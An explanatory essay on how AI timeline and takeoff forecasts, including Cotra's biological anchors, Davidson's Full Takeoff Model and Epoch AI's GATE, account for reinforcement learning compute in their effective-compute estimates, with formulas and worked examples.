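# How AI timeline and takeoff models count reinforcement learning compute

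## Effective compute and three ways to count reinforcement learning

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as doing all of a software company's coding. Takeoff models describe how AI then progresses from automating part of the work to far surpassing people, and how long that takes. Many models of both kinds rely on effective compute, the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an ability requires and how fast the supply will grow, then calculates when it will reach the required amount.

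Until recently "the computation that goes into training" hardly needed a definition. Nearly all of it was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the share at 90 to 99% at the time when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, has since overtaken it at the leading companies. The post-training researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of their compute, while RL and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%. (These are shares of everything the companies' chips do,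 not of any one model's training run, and the later quarters are projections.)

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and all of its gains over 18 months came from post-training and RL. A measure that counts only pretraining compute would show no growth in OpenAI's flagship models over that period. Forecasts therefore need a rule for counting RL compute, and they use different ones.

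### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large amounts of text or other data, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to improve the predictions. The compute required rises with the size of the model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter per token. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that uses 42 billion parameters for each token and that Xiaomi pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

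RL comes afterwards. Its dominant form now uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code with tests. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in an attempt matched the known best line and 0 otherwise. Forecasters often use "reasoning training" to mean RL that teaches a model to use long chains of thought, usually combined with some supervised fine-tuning on worked examples.

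In one step of RL described in Xiaomi's report, the model receives 1,568 tasks and makes 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 in all, and each attempt runs to well over 100,000 tokens. Graders then score the attempts, partly by running tests and partly by using AI models to compare the 16 solutions with one another. The training algorithm raises the probability of attempts that scored better than the others at the same task and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) starts from a basic algorithm in which the learning signal is an attempt's reward minus the average of its group. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, and Xiaomi's system discards the group, even though generating and scoring it has already used compute.

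A large part of RL compute goes to generating attempts. Pretraining makes passes over a fixed body of data, but RL cannot reuse the same attempts for long because each update changes the model and what it would generate, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Generation's share depends on the system and the unit of measurement. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 84% of RL time for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70% of computational resources at 16,000 tokens. For the larger MiMo model, Xiaomi gives 43.8% of cost for generation, 12.7% for grading and 43.5% for the updates. The gap is partly due to engineering. In the older setup, every chip waits for the longest attempt in the batch, and *History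 Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about three quarters of the generation phase. Xiaomi's system instead interrupts unfinished attempts and resumes them in the next round. Because generation time can include this idling, its share of time overstates its share of arithmetic. Even on Xiaomi's figures, though, generation and grading together account for more than half of the cost of RL.

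Here RL compute means all of this, including the generation. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs a finished model. The chips do much the same thing in both cases. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that developers have learned to get better answers from extra inference compute mostly through the long chains of thought that RL teaches. Part of the benefit of RL is therefore that users can make good use of more inference compute.

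### Effective compute

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), explains effective compute with a graph. Draw capability against training compute for the software of some reference year. Better algorithms or better data let developers reach each level of capability with less compute, so the curve moves to the left. The size of the move is the software efficiency, S: how many units of computation at the reference date one unit is worth today. With C for training compute,

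E = S × C

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the reference year, when S is 1. A year later, the developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and its software is three times as efficient. Effective compute is then 3 × 4 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is how much the developer would have needed to build an equally capable model with the old software. Forecasters usually work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because multiplication then becomes addition: log E = log S + log C. In this example, software contributes 0.48 OOMs and hardware 0.60, for a total of 1.08.

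Researchers infer S as a residual. They measure capability, count the compute, and attribute to software whatever the compute does not explain. Changing what counts as compute therefore also changes S.

Ho adds two cautions. First, the curve may not move in parallel. In an experiment he cites, a modern Transformer (the standard architecture of language models) had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so a single value of S holds only at a given scale. Second, existing estimates of S come mostly from pretraining. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to measure a trend there, although forecasts now have to include it.

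### One budget, different effects

Two uses of compute are interchangeable as spending if they draw on the same chips and budget. They are interchangeable in effect, or fungible, if moving a unit of compute from one to the other leaves capability unchanged. Forecasts that refer only to "training compute" tend to treat uses that share chips and a budget as if they were also fungible.

Spending on pretraining and spending on RL are nearly interchangeable, since a company can pretrain on a cluster one month and run RL on it the next. But a dollar buys fewer operations in RL. *SortedRL* notes that memory bandwidth is the main limit on generation, because the chip's arithmetic units wait while it reloads the model's parameters and its record of the text so far. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, accordingly assume that pretraining achieves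 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5 to 20% (their appendix gives 1 to 10% for RL). Their main figures imply that a dollar of RL buys perhaps half as many operations as a dollar of pretraining, and the appendix figure implies far fewer. Anyone who adds pretraining and RL together therefore has to decide whether to add dollars or FLOP.

It is much more doubtful that reinforcement learning and pretraining compute are interchangeable in effect. Epoch AI's essay on compute-based policies compares GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's first reasoning model at its highest setting. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have made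 almost no difference. This is good evidence that the two kinds of compute were not equivalent at that time, but it does not give a clean exchange rate, meaning the amount of one that yields the same gain as a given amount of the other. OpenAI has not published the compute, the link between o1 and GPT-4o is a best guess, and o1 also thinks for longer before it answers, so some of the gain comes from inference compute.

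The rate should also not be expected to be fixed. RL needs a capable pretrained model to start from. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the best use of a small compute budget was to spend almost all of it on pretraining. The best share for RL rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. The benefit of RL also depended on how performance was measured. RL clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try, but when the larger models had 16 tries, it added little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

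### Three formulas

RL compute is part of the total budget and cannot outgrow it forever. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* made this point when reasoning training was growing tenfold every few months and overall training compute about fourfold a year. Once RL compute is comparable to the total, its growth has to slow to the total's rate. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 55% for RL's share is roughly right, Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly reached that point, since the share has risen elevenfold and cannot double again. How this slowdown affects a forecast depends on where the forecast counts RL.

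To compare the options, suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 0.1 for RL. For its next model, it again uses 100 for pretraining but 10 for RL, and effective compute, judged by capability, rises tenfold.

The simplest treatment is one pool:

E = S × (C_pre + C_RL)

Epoch AI counts this way when it estimates a model's training compute, adding pretraining and post-training compute without weighting either. In the invented case, the pool grows by only about a tenth, or 0.04 OOMs, so the other 0.96 OOMs of the tenfold rise still have to go into S. A reasonable argument for pooling is that a developer who divides a budget well will stop where the last unit of compute adds as much capability in either use, so small transfers between the two leave capability unchanged. If developers always divide well, the total budget is enough to predict capability. But that doesn't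 mean capability rises with the total at the old pretraining rate, which the formula assumes if S keeps to its earlier trend. A one-pool forecast also doesn't slow when growth in RL compute slows to the pace of the total budget.

RL can also count as algorithmic progress:

E = S × C_pre, with the gain from RL inside S

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats o1 in this way, attributing it to a major innovation rather than to much more training compute. One can then state its benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to match it. In the invented case, S rises tenfold and C stays the same. This seems fair for o1, because the method was new and the run was probably small. It fits o3 less well. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that Epoch AI thinks almost certainly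 refers to reasoning compute, and a tenfold larger run of a known method is an increase in hardware spending. Counted this way, the growth of S drops when RL compute slows to the pace of the budget, and a forecaster who has extrapolated from the years of faster growth overestimates progress.

The remaining option is to give RL an input of its own, so that capability is some function f(C_pre, C_RL). A simple version is

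log E = log S + log C_pre + b log C_RL

where b says how many OOMs of effective compute one OOM of RL compute is worth. With b = 0.3, ten times the RL compute does as much as doubling pretraining. In the invented case b = 0.5 accounts for the whole rise, since RL grew by two OOMs, and S does not move. The formula breaks down for a model with no RL, whose effective compute would be zero, so it needs a starting point at which some RL is already in place. When RL compute slows to the pace of the budget, its contribution falls to b times the budget's growth, and progress slows unless pretraining speeds up enough to compensate. Progress per unit of budget would still be faster than in a one-pool forecast with the same S: if both inputs grow in step with the budget, E grows as the budget to the power 1 + b.

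A constant b is probably too simple. Khatri and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and found that the success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C_RL)^B)

R_0 is the starting success rate, C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has been achieved, B is the steepness of the curve, and A is the highest success rate that any amount of RL compute can reach. A was higher for a larger pretrained model. It also rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the arithmetic in the model's last layer was done at higher precision, so the ceiling also depends on software.

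In most of the chess runs of Shen and colleagues, which ended well before any ceiling, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the success rate. That amount was larger for models that had seen more pretraining data. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics. In this picture, pretraining sets both the success rate from which RL starts and how much it rises with RL compute.

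These curves show success rates on particular tests, so a forecaster would still have to convert them into effective compute. A curve can flatten because the test has no harder problems left. But if the ceiling is real, a slowdown in RL compute matters less as a model approaches it, and further progress requires raising the ceiling through more pretraining or better methods.

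## Biological anchors and the Full Takeoff Model: one training requirement

Much of the method behind today's forecasts comes from two models that predate reasoning training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. In 2023 Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model on her estimate to work out how quickly AI would go from automating part of the economy's cognitive work to automating all of it. Both models represent the difficulty of the goal as a single amount of training compute. Neither has a separate variable for RL, but Cotra considered RL at some length, and it affects her estimate through what she calls the effective horizon length.

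### Cotra's formula

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) combines six rough estimates of the training requirement, all based on biology. One is based on the computation a human brain does while growing up and comes to about 10^28 FLOP after an upward adjustment, while another uses the computation of all of evolution since early neurons and comes to about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra puts the most weight on three estimates that treat the AI as a neural network with roughly the brain's computing power.

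These start from her figure for the brain, about 10^15 FLOP per second. To allow for the quality of 2020 architectures, she assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second" (a second of the model's experience when it runs at human speed). Neural networks of the time did a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, and from that ratio she gets about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. A larger network also needs more training samples, and she takes the relationship from past results. The formula is

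training FLOP = F × H × K P^α

where F is FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, K P^α is the number of samples, and H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that each sample takes.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of H, which is roughly the average amount of data a model must process to show with reasonable confidence whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. When a model is trained to predict the next word, each prediction can be scored immediately, so H can be about a second. If a game-playing model's moves are scored only at the end of the game, H can be as long as the game. Noisy or rare feedback also increases H.

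Cotra estimates the compute needed to train an AI that learns to play unfamiliar video games as fast as people do. She assumes 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, since people need hours to get good at a new game. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 samples, so training takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP and costs $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. If one second of experience per sample were enough, training would cost about $55,000.

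For transformative AI, H was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and divided the range into three parts:

| Horizon | Median length | Median requirement | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | Predicting text; RL with quick ratings or software tests |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | Tasks whose results arrive within hours or days |
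| Long | about 1 year | 10^38 FLOP | Self-play over simulated years; feedback only on a finished novel or proof |

Nearly all of the seven OOMs between the top and bottom rows come from H.

### Late feedback and the cost of RL

RL appears at both ends of the table. One of Cotra's short-horizon examples is a coding model that developers improve with RL, rewarding it when its code runs and passes unit tests. This is close to what AI companies now do. At the long end, she imagines populations of agents that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, trained with RL or evolutionary methods that reward results over several subjective years. She takes this seriously because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution shaped human learning over generations that lasted months or years.

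So RL increases the compute needed per sample only when the feedback is late, rare or noisy. Cotra thinks RL problems tend to have longer horizons than text prediction, though horizons vary a lot within each category. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* gives her formula some support. It found that the compute requirement in RL environments still followed a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, but that the multiplier varied widely between environments.

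Cotra comes closest to dividing training into stages when she discusses models that need samples of different lengths. Suppose 99% of samples take one second and 1% take an hour. The average is then 37 seconds, and the long samples use 97% of the compute. If a transformative model needs even a small share of year-long samples, they will use most of the compute. Cotra also considers the view that predicting text teaches a model nearly all the concepts it needs, and that longer tasks need only a little extra training. She also tries a compromise in which a fraction q of the samples has the shortest horizon, a fraction q of the remainder has a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes with q = 0.8 and 4.4 years with q = 0.2. She ends up very uncertain which of these is right.

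Reasoning training partly tests whether most of a model's ability comes from text prediction. Cotra equates GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with about 3,000 years of human reading, or a third of a second per token. At that rate, a 100,000-token attempt of the kind Xiaomi uses in RL lasts almost nine subjective hours, which is the middle of her medium range, and the model may get a single score for it. If companies had needed as many of these samples as her formula requires for a model of that size, RL would have cost thousands of times as much as pretraining. Epoch AI guessed that RL for o1 cost less than a tenth as much as pretraining. That favours the view that most of the ability comes from text prediction, at least for tasks with checkable answers. The later growth of RL's share of company budgets is weaker evidence against this view, because it reflects what companies choose to spend,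 not the minimum that an ability requires.

Cotra had anticipated several ways the horizon might be shorter than the task. People can reward behaviour that they expect to bring good results later. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together, and then train the model to imitate the result. Some long-term behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. It managed this largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

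None of this affects how she counts the supply of compute. RL with late feedback raises the training requirement, but a FLOP of RL counts towards it the same as a FLOP of pretraining. If RL proves unusually efficient, a forecaster using her formula can lower H or attribute the gain to better algorithms, but the formula has no conversion rate between RL and pretraining FLOPs to adjust.

### The 2050 median

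To estimate a date, Cotra projected how fast better algorithms would lower the requirement and how fast cheaper chips and larger budgets would raise the compute of the largest training run. Her median date for the largest run to meet the requirement was around 2050. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten.

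The retrospective attributes the late date mostly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when the actual figure was closer to 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her evidence did not include gains from post-training language models.

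### Davidson's gap

Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary adjustments and could make them within a year. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, 20% automation requires 10^32 FLOP and full automation requires 10^36. This difference of four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap, which Epoch AI later carried over into its GATE model.

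The estimate of four OOMs is a compromise between conflicting evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would put the gap at about five OOMs. The relationship between brain size and intelligence suggests only two. The gap also depends on horizon length. If short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks but some of the others need month-long samples, the gap is more than five OOMs. Late-feedback RL therefore affects Davidson's model the same way it affects Cotra's, by increasing the compute that the hardest tasks require.

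The supply side is one equation:

E = S × (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent on FLOP in the largest training run)

Davidson puts all forms of algorithmic progress into S. In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the mathematics, a single "biggest training run" determines how many tasks AI can automate. The model treats that run's compute as one pool, so any gain from moving compute from pretraining to RL has to count as a rise in S.

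### Three years to cross it

Davidson first estimates how long the crossing would take with no help from AI. Once investors understand what AI is worth, he expects the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run to triple each year until it reaches a limit. Effective compute then grows by 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 later, so four OOMs take about eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives twelve years. When he lets AI contribute to research and to the wider economy, the time falls to five years. He also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and got a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043.

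AI shortens the crossing mainly by speeding up research. Davidson's fit to historical data implies that the returns to software research, r, are about 1.25, meaning that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of S. If AI takes over half of the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. With very large numbers of AIs, it could rise as much as eightfold. Faster research raises S, which increases effective compute and lets the next AI automate more tasks. A shortage of compute for experiments can slow this loop, and later models of a software intelligence explosion represent this constraint in detail.

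RL could make estimates of r too high. Forecasters estimate r by comparing past growth in S with past research effort. If they count RL's gains in S, and some of those gains came from applying more compute to a known method, they credit researchers with progress that came from the extra compute. Davidson's data are too old to have this problem, but anyone who refits the model to the years since 2024 must account for it.

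Davidson leaves training data and environments out of the model and notes that takeoff could be slower if they take long to build up. This omission matters more now because RL uses up large numbers of tasks with reliable graders. If a company had plenty of chips but too few good tasks, the model would not account for the shortage.

Davidson does allow for a trade-off between training compute and the compute used to run AI. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought such methods might reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, and including them makes his best-guess date about five years earlier. Reasoning training teaches models to make use of longer thinking, so some of its benefit belongs in this trade-off. A forecaster who also includes that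 benefit in S counts it twice.

In this framework, the forecast depends heavily on whether the last tasks need training with very late feedback. When Davidson repeated the simulations with a training requirement centred on 10^31 FLOP, which is also Cotra's median for short horizons, the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

### From 2.5 times a year to 12

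In 2025 John Crox, whose work the Astral Codex Ten retrospective draws on, reran the model with newer data. Under the original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5 times a year. In Epoch AI's data, training compute grew four to five times a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew about 12 times a year. Astral Codex Ten compares an expected 3.6 times with an actual 10.7. Crox kept r at 1.25 and matched the faster software progress by setting research inputs to grow 2.4 times a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

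He also lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He judged that systems of late 2024, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated their effective compute at roughly 10^27 FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five.

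The original interactive model put full automation in 2040. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034, the lower training requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox then built scenarios in which growth slows to different degrees as training runs become too expensive. Their dates for full automation range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

Crox's growth rate mostly leaves out gains from post-training. The threefold figure for algorithms comes largely from pretraining, and although the compute figure can include RL, there was still little RL in 2024. The gains enter through his 2.5% figure instead. Some of o1's abilities came from reasoning training, so RL made the AI of 2024 look closer to full automation. Without RL, Crox might have chosen 1%, his conservative value. The remaining distance would then have been 0.7 OOMs longer, adding about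 eight months at a growth rate of 12x per year. Crox therefore counts the RL gains up to late 2024 as a one-time step and assumes that progress then continues at the pretraining rate.

Crox acknowledged that he had not dealt with RL and inference scaling in depth. He wrote that if they had raised algorithmic progress from threefold a year to tenfold or more, his aggressive scenario would be the best guide. That scenario had AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026, which was too early, but progress does seem to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluator METR, wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January 2026 already looked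 much too conservative.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, links the acceleration to RL. It concerns the length of tasks that an AI can complete, measured in human working time, which differs from Cotra's horizon length despite the similar name. That length had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling about every three and a half, without faster growth in the cost of compute. The post attributes this to companies scaling up RL while it was still a small part of training, and predicts that the old pace will return once RL takes a sizeable share. In the Full Takeoff Model, the fast period would appear as a jump in the growth of S. A forecaster who fitted r or the growth of research inputs to those years would extend the faster growth into the takeoff.

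According to Astral Codex Ten, the change of pace in 2024 was too small to matter much for Cotra's forecast, which had about twelve OOMs to cover. That is reasonable for a forecast made in 2020. But on Crox's numbers, only about five OOMs remained at the end of 2024, and an extra OOM from RL would bring full automation forward by almost a year.

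## Epoch's GATE model: three places where reinforcement learning could enter

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how AI automation would affect the world economy. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI described it in *GATE* (March 2025). It has a single training requirement for full automation, as Davidson's model does, but unlike his it also calculates how much the world would find it worthwhile to invest. In each simulated year, a "social planner" divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software to maximise the long-run welfare of an average household. Investment in AI automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment.

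GATE has no variable for reasoning training. A user who wants to include it could count it as training compute, as software efficiency, or as a better way of using inference compute. The same gain in capability affects the simulation differently depending on which option the user chooses.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

The planner has a stock of effective compute, equal to the world's physical computing capacity multiplied by software efficiency S, which is 1 at the start of 2025. Part of it goes to training and the rest to running AI systems. The size of the largest training run so far is C_T, in effective FLOP. Since a model can do more when it has more inference compute, GATE adjusts C_T upwards:

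capability = C_T × i^(1/m)

Here i is the factor by which a model can usefully increase its inference compute, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute equivalent to one order of magnitude of training compute.

Capability then determines f, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. This share stays at its starting value, f_0, until capability reaches a threshold. From there it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of capability, and it reaches 100% at the training requirement, T. If G is the distance from the threshold to T in OOMs, then between those two points

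f = f_0 + (1 − f_0) × (log capability − log T + G) / G

The paper's appendix gives these values:

| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Training requirement, T | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| G, as a share of the distance from that run to T | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Share of tasks automated at the start, f_0 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
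| Highest possible software efficiency | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 |
| Inference multiplier, i | 10^5 | 10^3 to 10^7 |
| Inference OOMs per training OOM, m | 2 | 1 to 4 |

With the defaults, the largest run of early 2025 is 10.8 OOMs below T, and G is 5.9 OOMs, somewhat wider than Davidson's gap of four OOMs. (One heading in the appendix has 0.52 instead of 0.55, which would make G 5.6.) Automation starts to rise at a capability of about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each further OOM lets AI do another 15% of tasks. The inference adjustment adds 2.5 OOMs, so the simulation begins at a capability of 10^28.2. Training compute therefore has to grow about 230-fold before AI can do any new tasks.

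The default for T comes from Cotra's report, whose estimates assumed 2020 algorithms. GATE measures compute in FLOP used with 2025 software, but the appendix doesn't correct for the five years in between. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in the Epoch AI data that Crox used, the correction would be about 2.4 orders of magnitude. Without it, software gains from before 2025, including whatever RL contributed to o1, don't bring the simulated world closer to full automation. Crox's requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP is below GATE's range.

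### RL as part of one long training run

The equation for training is very simple. If D is the effective compute that the planner allots to training at a given moment, then

dC_T/dt = D

In effect, GATE assumes that the world trains a single model without stopping. Epoch AI acknowledges in GATE's documentation that this is not literally true, but argues that it hardly affects the results, because a few large runs account for most training compute and compute grows so fast that the newest additions make up most of the total.

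The paper adds that real development is already close to continuous. A footnote lists the phases: pretraining, training on synthetic data, RL from human feedback, training for specialised tasks, and regular updates. RL from human feedback is an older technique in which the reward reflects people's judgements of a model's answers. Reasoning training isn't listed, but the equation is the one-pool formula and doesn't distinguish between phases, so a FLOP of any kind of RL adds as much to C_T as a FLOP of pretraining.

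For the hypothetical developer whose extra RL raised effective compute tenfold, C_T would grow by 0.04 OOMs. Above the automation threshold, that would automate another 0.6% of tasks, compared with 15% for a full tenfold gain. To reproduce the developer's tenfold gain, a GATE user has to enter the other 0.96 OOMs elsewhere.

The planner also chooses only the total amount of training compute, not how to divide it between pretraining and RL. If RL gives better returns on compute for a few years, the planner cannot shift compute towards it.

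### RL as software efficiency

Software efficiency is the obvious place for the missing gain. The documentation counts both better algorithms and better data as improvements in S, which would seem to cover new RL methods and good tasks to practise on. S grows at the rate

growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

where I is annual spending on software research and θ is a constant that fits the equation to recent growth. The term S^(−φ) reflects the assumption that improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Λ slows growth as S approaches a ceiling, S_max:

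Λ = (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_start)

S starts at 1, so a ceiling of 10^4 leaves room for four orders of magnitude of improvement, and Λ starts at 1. A tenfold gain from RL, counted as software, uses up one of the four and lowers Λ to 0.75. All later software progress is a quarter slower than it would have been without the ceiling.

The size of this effect depends on a number that nobody knows. The paper itself has two defaults, 10^4 in its table and 10^5 in the text, and the higher one would lower Λ only to 0.8. The current documentation settles on 10^4 but considers anything from 100 to 10^12 plausible, which gives a Λ between 0.5 and 0.92 after the same gain. Three rough arguments lie behind these figures:

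- A theoretical minimum for image classification suggests that a leading classifier used about ten OOMs more compute than necessary.
- A person's brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, some 12 OOMs less than Davidson's requirement for full automation.
- Algorithms have improved by about four OOMs since 2014, and another four seem more likely than not.

None of these arguments is about RL on a pretrained language model. The default follows the third argument, which extrapolates from language models and computer vision.

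With the paper's φ of 0.32, the rise in S slows software growth more than the ceiling does. A tenfold rise in S more than halves the growth rate for a given research budget and, together with the lower Λ, cuts it from 70% a year to about 25%. The documentation appears to imply a smaller φ of about 0.11, since it gives λ as 0.14 and the ratio of λ to φ as 1.25. Growth would then fall to about 41%. More research spending does little to restore the old rate, because with λ at 0.14 a tenfold increase multiplies the growth rate by only 1.38.

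If a user counts RL as software, GATE projects a jump in software progress followed by slower progress. This is reasonable if reasoning training was a discovery that researchers can make only once. But scaling up a known method doesn't use up ideas, and GATE would still slow later software progress as if it did.

Another problem is how GATE applies S. In the simple formula E = S × C, a rise in S increases the value of all the compute that went into a model. In GATE, C_T is a running total, and S affects only the compute that the planner adds from then on. Suppose C_T is 1 unit and would have grown to 4 over the next year. If S jumps tenfold at the start of the year, the planner adds 30 units instead of 3, and C_T reaches 31, almost eight times what it would have been. Most of the gain therefore arrives within a year, but only because training continues on a large scale. By contrast, SemiAnalysis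 reports that a series of OpenAI's reasoning models used the same pretrained model, so RL made earlier pretraining more valuable without repeating it.

Raising S causes the opposite problem for inference, where it takes full effect immediately. Inference in GATE also runs on effective compute, so a tenfold rise in S lets the same chips run ten times as many AI workers. But reasoning models usually need more computation per answer than their predecessors. If a user enters reasoning models' gains under S, AI labour becomes much cheaper in the simulation, when for many tasks it actually became more expensive to run.

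It may be better to treat RL as a change in the speed of software progress than as a single jump. GATE's initial rate of 70% a year means a doubling about every 16 months. The documentation cites an estimate of eight months for language models, but uses the slower pace because progress across all tasks is probably slower than progress on particular benchmarks. Cotra had made a similar assumption. A user could enter the eight-month figure instead, but software progress would then approach the same ceiling sooner.

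### RL as a larger inference multiplier

Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* paper (2025) gives reasoning models as an example of how extra inference compute lets AI automate more tasks, and the paper cites o1 on the same point. In this treatment, RL compute still counts toward C_T, but the benefit of longer thinking appears as a higher i.

The paper illustrates the equation with a training run of 10^30 FLOP, an i of 100 and an m of 2:

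10^30 × 100^(1/2) = 10^31

If RL taught models to make good use of 10,000 times as much inference compute instead of 100 times, the result would be 10^32. With GATE's default automation function, AI could do 10% of tasks with no extra inference compute, 17% with 100 times as much, and 32% with 10,000 times as much.

The extra tasks are expensive, though. GATE measures AI labour in "digital workers", each able to do as much of a task as one person. The cheapest task needs 10^15 effective FLOP per worker per year and the hardest 10^24. If a task requires more training than the largest run has had, GATE multiplies its running cost by

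(training the task requires / C_T)^m

In the example, a task that requires 10^32 FLOP is a factor of 100 beyond the training run, so running it requires 100^2, or 10,000, times the minimum inference compute. The world's inference compute at the start of the simulation could run about 14 billion workers on that task at the minimum, but only about 1.4 million with the multiplier. The planner may well leave such a task to people for the time being. The multiplier falls to 100 once C_T reaches 10^31, and to 1 at 10^32.

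This suits reasoning models better than S does. A higher i applies immediately to past training, and users pay for the extra ability each time they need it. GATE's default is already generous, since an i of 10^5 multiplies capability by about 316 and lowers the training run needed for full automation from 10^36.5 FLOP to 10^34. The default i comes from a 2023 Epoch AI study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that developers could raise inference compute by two to six orders of magnitude in return for less training, depending on the task. GATE uses four orders of magnitude and adds a fifth because developers often train models for longer than is efficient to make them cheap to run, and could stop doing so.

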